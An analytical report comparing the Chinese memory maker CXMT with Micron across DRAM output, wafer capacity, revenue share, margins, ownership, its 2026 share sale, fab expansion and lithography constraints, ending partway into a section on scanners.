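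Micron's share of the world's DRAM bits has to be estimated, here from revenue. SemiAnalysis puts 2025 DRAM revenue at $72.3 billion for Samsung, $52.1 billion for SK hynix and $37.2 billion for Micron, so Micron had 23% of the three companies' total. If all three earned the same average price per bit, Micron also had 23% of their bits. CXMT made 9% of the world's bits and smaller makers perhaps 2%, which would put Micron's share of the world total at about 20%. The price assumption is crude because SK hynix sells much more of the expensive HBM, and correcting for that alone would raise Micron's share somewhat.

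| | Share of bits | Share of wafers | Bits per wafer, world average = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, 2025, lower wafer share | 9% | 11% | 82 |
| CXMT, 2025, higher wafer share | 9% | 13% | 69 |
| CXMT, 2027 forecast | 12% | about 17% | 71 |
| Micron, 2025 | about 20% | about 17% | about 118 |

Micron's wafer share is its 355,000 wafers a month divided by the world total of about 2.04 million that SemiAnalysis's figures imply.

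By this method, the average Micron wafer provided 1.4 to 1.7 times as much memory as the average CXMT wafer in 2025. The die measurements, after allowing for HBM, give a ratio of about 1.85 for the end of 2026. Micron's older nodes can account for much of the difference between the two ratios. If Micron's 1z chips were about as dense as CXMT's G4, 1α's 28% gain in density over 1z means that a 1α wafer holds about 2.5 terabytes before yield losses, compared with 3.6 for 1β. If Micron had split its 2025 wafers equally between 1α and 1β, its average wafer would have provided about 1.5 times as much memory as CXMT's.

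Sales data provide a more recent check on how much memory each wafer produces. In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT had 9% of the world's DRAM revenue and Micron had 21%, according to Counterpoint. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price per bit was 5% to 10% below the three leaders' in the first quarter and expect the gap to widen gradually. Assuming a 10% gap, CXMT sold about 48% as many bits as Micron in the third quarter. Most of the chips sold in the summer would have started as wafers in the spring. If both companies expanded steadily along SemiAnalysis's path, CXMT had about 81% as many wafers as Micron that spring. Each CXMT wafer therefore produced about 59% as much memory as a Micron wafer. At that rate, Citrini's year-end capacity figures would give CXMT about 55% of Micron's output.

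The same calculation doesn't work for 2025 with that price gap. It would give Micron about four times CXMT's bits, or 36% of the world's, and Samsung about 70%, which together exceed 100%. CXMT's prices must have been much lower relative to the others' in 2025 than in early 2026, partly because the others sold more HBM.

The gap may also be a little smaller than the die measurements indicate, judging by manufacturing costs. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5 is more than 30% higher than the three leaders'. If Micron gets 2.1 times as many working bits from a commodity wafer, a difference of only 30% would mean that CXMT spends about 62% as much as Micron to process a wafer. An older process with fewer steps should be cheaper, but about 38% is a large saving. Either CXMT's cost per bit is well over 30% higher, which the estimate allows, or its wafers hold somewhat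 more bits relative to Micron's than the 2.1 ratio implies.

### How much CXMT's share of bits could grow

SemiAnalysis doesn't expect CXMT to catch up soon in output per wafer. In its forecast, the figure rises from 69% of the world average in 2025 to 71% in 2027, using year-end capacity for both years. If 11% is CXMT's average share of capacity for 2025, and the 2027 share is also averaged over the year, its output per wafer instead falls from 82% of the world average to about 73%. CXMT's chips are likely to become denser over that time, but so are everyone else's, and CXMT will be using more of its wafers for HBM.

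Counterpoint Research is slightly more pessimistic. Like SemiAnalysis, it puts CXMT at roughly 9% of world bit shipments in mid-2026, but it forecasts 11% by 2028, while SemiAnalysis forecasts 12% by 2027. Both firms expect similar growth in capacity, which Counterpoint forecasts will rise from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027. They broadly agree that CXMT's share of memory will grow by only two or three percentage points during a very large expansion of its fabs.

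Nomura is the outlier, forecasting that CXMT will produce about 18% of the world's DRAM bits by the end of 2028. 404kresearch checked this against the growth rates in Nomura's own charts. Those rates give CXMT about 17% if its starting share is 10%, about 15% if it is the 9% that SemiAnalysis and Counterpoint use, and only 13% or 14% if it is 8%.

Even 15% would require CXMT to get many more bits from each wafer. Nomura forecasts that CXMT's wafer shipments will grow by 20% to 25% a year and its bit shipments by 40% to 45%, so bits per wafer would have to rise by about 16% a year, or 57% over three years. Moving every wafer from G4 to G5 might add 28%. Raising yield from 75% to 85% would add another 13%, and retiring the remaining G3 lines perhaps 5%. Together these come to about 52%, which is close to what the forecast requires. But CXMT would have to finish all three by 2028, and moving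 to G5 normally makes it harder to raise yield, since a new node starts with low yields.

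## Market share, prices and profit

In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's revenue was about 44% of Micron's DRAM revenue. This revenue gap is close to the gap in memory output and much wider than the gap in wafers.

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue was below 1% in 2023, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). The shares since mid-2025, as Counterpoint Research estimates them, are:

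| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 32% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce's estimates, given to one decimal place, are similar. They put CXMT's share at 7.6% in the first quarter and 9.5% in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). For the third quarter, Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's market total as $192.6 billion. Subtracting Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and three Taiwanese makers leaves $18.8 billion for CXMT and the smallest suppliers.

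CXMT's reported revenue implies a market share of about 9%. The company reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, or $17.6 billion at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, in 长鑫科技's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), its filing to the Shanghai exchange. That is 8.8% of a $200 billion market, which is roughly Counterpoint's total, or 9.1% of TrendForce's.

So the drop from 10% to 9% is probably smaller than it looks. A fall from 9.5% to 9.1% would produce the same rounded figures. CXMT also kept gaining on Micron while its share of the whole market slipped:

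| DRAM revenue, $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| CXMT | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| CXMT relative to Micron | 34% | 41% | 44% |

In 2025 the ratio was only 23%. SK Hynix was the company that took share in the third quarter, with revenue up 43%.

### Why Counterpoint first gave 7%

Counterpoint put CXMT's market share at 7% in its first ranking for the second quarter, published on 4 August. That suggested a fall from 8% in the first quarter, but Counterpoint raised the second-quarter figure to 10% in early September.

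Counterpoint hasn't explained the change, but the likely reason is that its August ranking had to rely on an estimate. CXMT released its half-year accounts only at the end of August, as TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) shows. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT had told investors to expect more than $16 billion for the half-year. It had earned $7.3 billion in the first quarter, which left about $9 billion or a little more for the second. A 7% share implies between $10 billion and $11 billion for the second quarter, but the actual figure was $14.6 billion.

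The other companies' shares fit this explanation. Adding $4 billion to CXMT's revenue and changing nothing else would lower Samsung's share from 39% to 38% and SK Hynix's from 26% to 25%, which are the revisions Counterpoint made.

Two press reports confused the market share figures. Chen (2026), in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*, wrote that CXMT's market share had risen 716% to 7%. That would put its share a year earlier below 1%, but it was actually 4%, so the 716% must be growth in revenue. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) combines CXMT's revised share with its rivals' old ones, so the shares of the four largest companies alone add up to 100%.

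### The third-quarter results

CXMT's revenue of 118.7 billion yuan was 613% higher than a year earlier and 19% higher than in the second quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 89.5%. In 2023 it was −113%, so CXMT spent more than two yuan making each yuan's worth of memory it sold. The margin rose to −4.7% in 2024 and 37.8% in 2025.

CXMT's total net profit grew by 19% from the second quarter to the third, in line with revenue, and reached 89.0 billion yuan. *长鑫科技第三季度营收超千亿，但净利润环比仅增长3%* (郑, 2026) reported growth of only 3%, but that figure covers only the 54.4 billion yuan that belongs to CXMT's own shareholders. The rest went to outside investors who hold majority stakes in some of CXMT's fabs, and their share of the profit rose from about 29% to 39%.

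CXMT took in 269 billion yuan, or about $39.5 billion, in the first nine months. In June, Wang and colleagues thought full-year revenue could exceed $50 billion. CXMT needs only $10.5 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that figure, so it will almost certainly exceed it by a wide margin.

### Price and volume

Most of this growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter CXMT shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, and its average selling price rose by about 57%:

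1.11 × 1.57 = 1.74

CXMT's revenue grew by about 74% in the first quarter of 2026. At constant prices it would have grown by 11%. The price per bit had already risen by 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 68% in the fourth, so by early 2026 it was more than four times as high as in the second quarter of 2025.

CXMT's revenue then nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis's figures show its wafer capacity growing by only about 7% a quarter, so most of the increase probably came from higher prices. If CXMT shipped 10% more memory, its average price rose by 78%. Some of that rise may have come from selling more of its higher-priced products. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*, CXMT's revenue from servers has passed its revenue from phones for the first time.

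CXMT's revenue grew by 19% in the third quarter, and its accounts show roughly how much of that came from price and how much from volume. Its gross margins imply that the chips it sold cost 12.35 billion yuan to make in the second quarter and 12.43 billion in the third, an increase of less than 1%. If the cost per bit didn't change, CXMT sold hardly any more memory, and nearly all the growth came from higher prices. CXMT says that its unit costs fell over the year. If they fell by 5% in the quarter, volume rose by about 6% and price by about 13%.

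World DRAM shipments rose by only about 4% in the third quarter, while revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The 4% is probably growth on the previous quarter. If so, TrendForce's figure of 24.5% revenue growth implies that the average price rose by about 20% in three months, to $1.90 a gigabit, or about $30 for a 16-gigabit chip.

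These prices can also be used to check the wafer estimates against CXMT's sales. If CXMT sold at 10% below the world average price, its $17.6 billion in sales came from about 10.3 billion gigabits. At an 80% yield, a G4 wafer has 780 working dies and holds about 12,500 gigabits, so CXMT would have needed roughly 275,000 wafers a month. At a 75% yield, it would have needed 293,000. SemiAnalysis's path gives a capacity of just under 300,000 wafers a month for the spring, when CXMT would have started most of those wafers. The price and the yield are both assumptions, but a capacity far from 300,000 would be hard to reconcile with CXMT's accounts.

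### Prices and costs per bit

CXMT's average memory price is 5% to 10% below the leaders'. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the leaders selling more server memory, and they reject the common view that Chinese makers undercut everyone else.

Costs differ more, by over 30% per bit for DDR5. Even so, the same analysts put CXMT's operating margin at about 70% in the first quarter, against 73% for SK Hynix, 81% for Samsung and 84% for Micron. When chips sell for ten times what they cost to make, a 30% difference in cost changes the margin by only about three percentage points. High margins in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that CXMT has become an efficient manufacturer.

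The difference would show if prices fell. The table below starts from CXMT's third-quarter gross margin and assumes that CXMT's price is 10% below the leaders', its cost per bit is 30% above theirs, and costs do not change.

| Fall in prices | CXMT's gross margin | Leaders' gross margin on standard DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 79% | 86% |
| 75% | 58% | 71% |
| 90% | −5% | 28% |

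CXMT could absorb a very large fall in prices. But in a long slump it would be the first of the four to lose money on each chip, because prices could drop another 31% from its break-even point before the leaders stopped covering their production costs.

A fall of 90% would take CXMT's prices back to about their level in spring 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter was 7.1 times that of a year earlier. If its volume grew by about a third, in line with its capacity, its prices rose more than fivefold, on top of the 63% increase in the third quarter of 2025. Reversing both increases would mean a fall of about 89%. CXMT would then barely cover the cost of making its chips, and would lose money after paying for research and development, which cost 4.2 billion yuan in the third quarter.

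The table is probably also slightly too favorable to CXMT. Much of a chip's cost is depreciation on the fab, which doesn't fall when orders do, so the cost per bit rises if machines sit idle. But CXMT held 285 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, more than five times as much as at the end of 2025, and could cover years of losses as large as its early ones.

Near-term forecasts do not include such a fall in prices. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, and Counterpoint expects prices to stay strong through 2027, according to 凤凰网. Investors seem less sure. CXMT's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in October, as 郑 reported, amid doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure can last.

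### How revenue share can fall while capacity grows

A company's share of revenue depends on two things:

share of revenue = share of bits × (its own price ÷ the world average price)

New fabs increase the amount of DRAM CXMT can ship, but not the price it gets. If rivals' prices rise faster than CXMT's, its share of global DRAM shipments can grow while its share of revenue falls.

Something similar probably happened in the third quarter. American cloud companies had signed long-term supply agreements and then ordered more server modules, which pushed up contract prices. As a result, SK Hynix had the largest price increase of the three leaders. Samsung's average price rose because it shipped more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. CXMT makes almost no HBM, and server memory is a smaller share of its sales.

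HBM hasn't always helped its makers in this way. Its price per bit is high, but in the second quarter it rose more slowly than the price of ordinary DRAM. On TrendForce's figures, SK Hynix, which had the most HBM in its shipments, fell from a 28.8% share to 24.9%, while CXMT's share rose by almost two percentage points. In May, TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* put margins on server modules temporarily above those on HBM, because the two are priced differently, and forecast that HBM prices would eventually catch up. In the third quarter, HBM still made up a smaller part of DRAM revenue than a year earlier, because HBM revenue had nearly doubled while DDR revenue had grown by 500%.

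HBM prices may now have begun to catch up with those of other DRAM. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter with HBM included, and 10% to 15% without it. Counterpoint also expects rivals' HBM4 to put more pressure on CXMT's share. Using the middle of each range, if CXMT got only the smaller increase and its share of bits stayed the same, its share of revenue would slip from 9.1% to 8.7%.

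To prevent that, CXMT would have to increase its shipments about 4% faster than the rest of the market in a single quarter. Its wafer capacity is growing about 5% faster than the world's, which would be just enough if shipments depended only on wafer capacity. But Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also getting more memory from their existing wafer capacity by moving to denser nodes. Wang and colleagues expect the price gap to keep widening as servers take a larger share of the market and HBM prices rise in 2027. CXMT could complete this year's expansion, come within 10% of Micron's wafer capacity, and still have about 9% of the world's DRAM revenue.

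## How CXMT grew and whether it can stay level with Micron

CXMT's capacity grew from about 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to at least 240,000 by the end of 2025. The company started with technology from a bankrupt German chipmaker and hired engineers who knew how to use it, and public investors kept funding its fabs through years of losses. It has been growing much faster than Micron, but this may not last. SemiAnalysis forecasts that each company will add 235,000 wafers a month between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. CXMT will add more of that capacity early, so the gap will narrow in 2026 and then widen again.

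### Technology from Qimonda

CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, had no DRAM technology when he started. He had worked in Silicon Valley and then founded GigaDevice, which designs flash memory chips but doesn't run fabs. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had built up four decades of DRAM patents. Buying one of those companies wasn't an option, since a Chinese attempt to acquire Micron had failed in 2015, according to Tech Buzz China and TP Huang (2026) in *CXMT: China's Largest A-Share IPO This Year Is a Memory Test*.

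The alternative was Qimonda, Europe's leading DRAM maker until it went bankrupt in January 2009. In June 2015 Polaris Innovations, part of a Canadian patent-licensing group, bought roughly 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for about €30 million. Polaris licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in December 2019, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT's leaders have also said the company obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

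The most useful part of this was a cell design with a buried wordline. The wordline is the wire that switches on all the transistors in a row. Qimonda's engineers sank it into a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface. This reduces the area of a cell by 25% without any finer printing, from 8F² to 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature. It also lengthens the path through the transistor, which reduces leakage and helps the cell keep its charge. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all use buried wordlines today, so CXMT began with a layout that it could keep shrinking.

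Qimonda had developed the design for a 46-nanometre process. A 6F² cell on that process takes up about 0.0127 square micrometres, more than six times the area of a cell on CXMT's G4 node. CXMT therefore had to do most of the shrinking after it got the technology.

The patent licence probably did more to reduce CXMT's risk of being sued over its chips than to help it make the first ones. CXMT released its first DDR4 chip in September 2019, three months before it signed the licence, so its engineers must already have had a working process.

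### Engineers

Technical documents rarely contain everything a factory needs to know, such as which problems are worth fixing first when yields are low. CXMT hired people with that experience. One was Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a technical consultant who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and had led early work on the type of capacitor CXMT uses. Another was Ping Er-xuan, who runs CXMT's assessment of future technology and had worked in the United States for Micron, SanDisk and the machine maker Applied Materials. Qimonda had employed 400 to 500 engineers at a research centre in Xi'an. Another Chinese company bought the centre, but Wang and colleagues think CXMT benefited as individual engineers left.

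CXMT also recruited heavily in Taiwan and South Korea. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked there, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any leaks helped, because stolen process details and engineers' legitimate experience would both have raised CXMT's yields. Even with any such help, CXMT hasn't caught up with Samsung, since its G4 node is still about three generations behind the newest one.

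By 2019 CXMT had one working fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, as Tech Buzz China and Huang report. It made 8-gigabit chips on a 19-nanometre process.

CXMT now uses its shares to keep its staff. According to the July 2026 listing notice from 中金公司, employees in its second share plan paid 0.108 yuan a share, while investors in the public sale paid 8.66 yuan, or 80 times as much. The employees' shares unlock over five years, by at most a fifth each year. CXMT recorded a cost of 6.0 billion yuan for these awards in 2025, more than three times the profit attributable to its shareholders that year.

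Keeping experienced people will matter even more as CXMT expands. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* estimates that going from three fabs to six or more would take thousands of experienced engineers. Building new fabs next to existing ones helps because staff can share what they know.

### Hefei's money

Private investors balked at the project in 2016, so the city of Hefei paid for most of it. Wang and colleagues say the city contributed 14.4 billion yuan, or 80% of a first phase costing 18 billion. Tech Buzz China and Huang also put the city's share at 80%, but of a project costing 150 billion.

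The two totals probably refer to the first phase and the full plan. The bank Nomura estimates that each additional 1,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity costs about $100 million, according to 404kresearch. At that rate, 18 billion yuan would pay for about 26,000 wafers a month, close to CXMT's capacity in 2019, and 150 billion yuan would pay for about 220,000, close to its capacity in 2025.

CXMT then lost money almost every year. By the end of 2025 its accumulated losses were 36.65 billion yuan, which the listing notice attributes to depreciation on new fabs and spending on research. It kept building despite the losses. In 2024 the loss attributable to its shareholders was 7.1 billion yuan, but the value of its buildings and machines rose from 84.5 billion to 153.1 billion yuan. Few private funds would have supported this for so long, because they have to return money to their investors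 on a fixed timetable. Hefei's investment companies never sold their shares, though they let their percentage stakes shrink as others invested.

The city also brought suppliers to the area, as it had done for the display maker BOE and the electric car maker NIO. Two chip packaging and testing companies are next to CXMT's fab or a street away, and one of them gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Another company supplies most of the fab's gases from a plant on the site.

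CXMT earned its shareholders a profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the half-year report from 长鑫科技. That is more than twice its accumulated losses. Hefei's patient investment kept the company alive until it could benefit from the AI boom, but nobody in 2016 could have counted on DRAM prices rising this much.

### Who owns CXMT and its fabs

Outside investors also paid for most of CXMT's expansion beyond its first fab. When CXMT went public, these investors owned more than two-thirds of Changxin Xinqiao, which runs a fab in Hefei, and of Changxin Jidian, which runs the Beijing fab. CXMT controls both subsidiaries through long-term voting agreements with local investment companies, including three from Yizhuang, the development zone where the Beijing fab stands.

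This allows CXMT to run a large fab after paying for less than a third of its equity, but it gives up most of the fab's profit. The group earned 7.1 billion yuan in 2025, of which only 1.9 billion, or 26%, belonged to CXMT's shareholders. The arrangement also depends on the partners keeping their agreements, which the listing notice includes among the company's risks.

CXMT's fastest-growing fabs now belong to two subsidiaries that it mostly doesn't own. Each subsidiary's revenue and profit rose by more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *长鑫科技三季度营收环比增约19.3%，公司管理层称已完成对长鑫集电增资* (2026), an article on the company's results briefing. CXMT put more capital into the Beijing subsidiary in August and increased its stake, and its managers expect the fab to contribute more to shareholders' profit as a result. The article doesn't give the amount or the new stake, and it carries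 a notice that AI wrote it from third-party data, so the details need confirming in a company filing. The capital increase doesn't affect comparisons with Micron's capacity, because analysts already count all the Beijing fab's wafers as CXMT's.

CXMT itself has no controlling shareholder, according to its filings. Immediately after the share sale, the largest stakes were:

| Shareholder | Stake |
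|---|---|
| Qinghui Jidian, an investment partnership | 19.5% |
| Changxin Jicheng, owned by the state | 10.5% |
| National IC Fund II, the central government's chip fund | 7.9% |
| Hefei Jixin, which holds employees' shares | 7.5% |
| Anhui Investment Group, owned by the provincial government | 7.1% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 3.5% |
| Hefei Chantou No. 1, an investment partnership | 1.7% |
| GigaDevice | 1.6% |

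The size of the state's stake depends on whether Qinghui Jidian counts as state-owned. The three state-owned investors in the table own about 25% of CXMT, or 45% if Qinghui is included. According to the listing notice, Qinghui has no controller, but Changxin Jicheng owns 48.9% of it, and Wang and colleagues treat Qinghui as Hefei's. They suspect that CXMT's dispersed ownership is partly meant to reassure foreign governments and investors about its ties to the Chinese state.

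### The July 2026 share sale

CXMT sold 6.69 billion new shares, or 10% of the enlarged company, at 8.66 yuan each, raising 57.9 billion yuan. The banks had an option to sell 15% more shares, which would have taken the total to 66.6 billion yuan. Trading began on 27 July. At the exchange rate in the listing notice, 57.9 billion yuan was about $8.5 billion. Press conversions of that amount range from $8.1 billion, in China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026), to $8.6 billion, in China Money Network's *CXMT Plans Second Memory-Chip Plant in Beijing Amid Expansion Drive* (2026).

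Members of the public applied for 244 times as many shares as CXMT had initially set aside for them, and the company went from 60 shareholders to almost 3.5 million.

CXMT raised about twice as much as it needed for its listed projects, none of which is a new fab. It planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on them, according to the official issue notice in the China Securities Journal (2026). Tech Buzz China and Huang divide this into 13.0 billion for upgrading DRAM technology, 7.5 billion for upgrading production lines and 9.0 billion for research.

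Counterpoint Research lists HBM3 among the things that money from the sale will fund, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. CXMT could still spend some of the extra money on HBM.

After fees and the listed projects, CXMT had at least 28 billion yuan left over. In September it said it would invest 35 billion yuan in wafer testing and product research, much of it from this surplus, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). Testing doesn't increase the number of wafers a fab can start, but CXMT has to test the extra chips from a larger fab before it can sell them.

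The share sale also supplied a fairly small part of CXMT's money. Its operations brought in 131.2 billion yuan in cash in the first half of 2026, more than twice what the sale raised. Nomura estimates that every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $100 million. At that rate, the roughly $42 billion CXMT held at the end of September would pay for more than 400,000 wafers a month of new capacity. Some of the cash may belong to subsidiaries with outside investors, and CXMT also has to pay for upgrades and research. Still, money is unlikely to limit its growth over the next few years. Construction time and the supply of engineers and chipmaking machines are more likely to do so.

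### Fabs running, under construction and proposed

Most recent reports about CXMT's fabs rely on the same anonymous sources, who spoke to Reuters. TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026), China Money Network and Tom's Hardware all repeat the news agency's account. Combined with the estimates from SemiAnalysis and Nomura, it gives this picture:

| Site | Status in August 2026 | Wafers a month | Expected timing |
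|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei, two fabs | Running | About 100,000 each | Already in production |
| Beijing, first fab | Running | About 100,000 | Full capacity in 2027 |
| Hefei, new fab | Under construction | Not public | Site fully running by about 2028 |
| Shanghai | Under construction | 200,000 in two phases (Nomura); over 400,000 eventually (SemiAnalysis) | First phase starts in 2027; expansion continues through 2028 |
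| Beijing, second fab | Proposed | Not public | No date |

Reuters reports that the projects could raise CXMT's total capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware includes the second Beijing fab in this figure.

The Shanghai fab will come too late to help CXMT reach 350,000 wafers a month in 2026. If CXMT's capacity was about 300,000 in August, the other 50,000 must come from Hefei and the existing Beijing site. Li reports that CXMT sped up construction and upgrades across its sites after investors subscribed to the share sale on 16 July. The faster work makes the forecast somewhat more plausible, but a fab begun in July couldn't be ready by December.

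The second Beijing fab would stand next to the first one in Yizhuang. According to the reports, CXMT wants at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) from the development zone, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of a modern DRAM fab, typically more than $10 billion. The figure may be a misprint for 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion), which is close to the cost of a fab. Either way, a project that was still looking for money in August 2026 is unlikely to add many wafers before the end of 2028.

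### CXMT and Micron to 2028

Micron is expanding too, with projects in the United States and Asia. It plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in American DRAM production alone, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis forecasts that most of Micron's new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. It expects Micron to add 30,000 wafers a month in 2026, 90,000 in 2027 and 115,000 in 2028, compared with 85,000, 70,000 and 80,000 for CXMT in the same years.

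Applying these additions to SemiAnalysis's estimates for the end of 2025 gives the following capacities, in thousand wafers a month:

| End of year | CXMT | Micron | Gap | CXMT relative to Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265 | 355 | 90 | 75% |
| 2026 | 350 | 385 | 35 | 91% |
| 2027 | 420 | 475 | 55 | 88% |
| 2028 | 500 | 590 | 90 | 85% |

By the end of 2028 the gap is 90,000 wafers, the same as at the end of 2025. CXMT is still better off in relative terms, because that gap is a smaller share of a larger total. On these figures, CXMT comes closest to Micron in December 2026, the month Citrini's forecast covers. Extending the 2026 trend would put CXMT ahead of Micron in 2027, but Micron's expansion speeds up that year.

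Wang and colleagues also expect CXMT's share of the world's wafer capacity to stop rising. They put it at about 17% at the end of both 2027 and 2028, because Samsung and SK hynix are expanding as well. The four companies together add 190,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026 and 395,000 in 2028.

These figures depend on Micron's starting capacity. Tech Buzz China and Huang cite industry estimates of around 320,000 wafers a month for Micron at the end of 2025, 35,000 lower than SemiAnalysis's figure. With the same additions, Micron would have 350,000 at the end of 2026, level with CXMT, and 555,000 by the end of 2028, against CXMT's 500,000. The starting point doesn't affect how much the gap widens after 2026, which depends only on how much capacity each company adds.

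Delays could change the result more. To meet the forecast, CXMT's additions in 2027 and 2028 can be slightly smaller than in 2026, but Micron has to add three times as many wafers in 2027 as in 2026, and even more in 2028. If each company added only three-quarters of what SemiAnalysis forecasts for those two years, CXMT would finish with about 463,000 wafers and Micron with about 539,000, a gap of 76,000. CXMT would draw level only if Micron's projects fell much further behind schedule than CXMT's.

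### Higher forecasts from Nomura and Citrini

Other analysts expect CXMT to grow faster. Their forecasts, in thousand wafers a month, are:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | 2030 | Average yearly addition after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 350 | 420 | 500 | – | 75 |
| Nomura | 350 | 450 | 550 | – | 100 |
| Citrini | 350 | – | – | 950 | 150 |

Nomura's forecast would put CXMT within 7% of SemiAnalysis's figure for Micron at the end of 2028, about as close as Citrini expects the two to be in December 2026. However, 404kresearch points out that an appendix to the bank's report gives CXMT's target for the end of 2026 as 300,000 wafers a month, while the profit forecast uses 350,000. Starting from the lower figure and adding 100,000 a year would give 500,000 at the end of 2028, the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT.

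Nomura's forecast also depends heavily on Shanghai. The bank tests what would happen if new sanctions delayed both phases there, which together account for 200,000 wafers a month, as much as CXMT is forecast to add in 2027 and 2028 combined. Without them, CXMT would therefore still have about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, far fewer than Micron.

If Citrini's figure of 950,000 wafers a month refers to the end of 2030, CXMT would have to add 150,000 wafers a month of capacity each year for four years, twice SemiAnalysis's pace. At a steady 150,000 a year, CXMT would reach 500,000 by the end of 2027 and pass Micron that year. That is hard to reconcile with the construction schedule, because the Shanghai fab will only be starting up then. If CXMT instead followed SemiAnalysis's forecast until the end of 2028, it would have to add 225,000 a year in 2029 and 2030, whereas no DRAM maker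 adds more than 115,000 in any year of that forecast.

Counterpoint expects slower growth. It reports that CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035. From Counterpoint's mid-2026 estimate of 320,000 wafers a month, capacity would grow to 640,000 in 2030 and 960,000 in 2035. CXMT would reach Citrini's total about five years later than Citrini expects.

Citrini's forecast is still possible, though. At Nomura's rate, another 600,000 wafers a month would cost about $60 billion over four years, which CXMT could probably afford if prices stayed high. There may also be enough room. Wang and colleagues think the Shanghai site could eventually reach 400,000 wafers a month. Added to CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026, that would make 750,000. The new Hefei fab and the second Beijing fab would then have to provide another 200,000. But CXMT would have to fill nearly all this space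 with machines by 2030, and Wang and colleagues see no sign yet that it is building faster than they forecast.

A fall in DRAM prices would make all these plans harder to carry out. The listing notice warns that prices could drop sharply if demand from AI disappoints while the new fabs are opening. Counterpoint thinks a DRAM maker needs at least 15% of the market to survive in the long run. It cites Taiwan's DRAM makers, which fell below that level in 2008, could no longer pay for their next fabs and ended up with about 3%. Counterpoint expects CXMT to have 11% of the world's DRAM bits by 2028.

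CXMT is in a stronger position than the Taiwanese companies were, because it has a large cash reserve and state investors who already supported it through the slump of 2022 and 2023, when producers had to cut output. If Micron delayed its fabs in the next slump and CXMT kept building, CXMT could catch up in wafers while neither company was making much money from them.

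## Lithography machines and export controls

CXMT is earning money much faster than it can spend it on fabs. In the first nine months of 2026, its cash and short-term investments rose by 281 billion yuan to 354 billion (about $52 billion), according to the third-quarter report from 长鑫科技. The book value of its plant, including unfinished construction, rose by only 14 billion yuan after depreciation.

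Immersion scanners, which print a chip's finer patterns, are the hardest machines for CXMT to get. Tom's Hardware points out that all DRAM makers need more of them to expand, and that ASML of the Netherlands and its Japanese rivals can't raise output quickly because each machine has tens of thousands of parts. CXMT also needs governments to allow the sales.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 immersion scanners are running in China, worth more than $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. @lithos_graphein is a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field. In the earlier round-number example, a fab needed 33 lithography machines for 100,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, CXMT would need about 50 more machines for the 150,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects it to add in 2027 and 2028. Even if all 50 were immersion scanners, they would cost about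 $3.5 billion, or 7% of the money CXMT has in hand. Citrini's forecast for 2030 would require about 200 machines.

### Printing with DUV and EUV

A scanner works somewhat like a slide projector, except that its lens shrinks the image of the mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The machine exposes one small field at a time, moving the wafer between exposures, until it has covered the whole wafer.

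The finest lines it can print depend on the light and the lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

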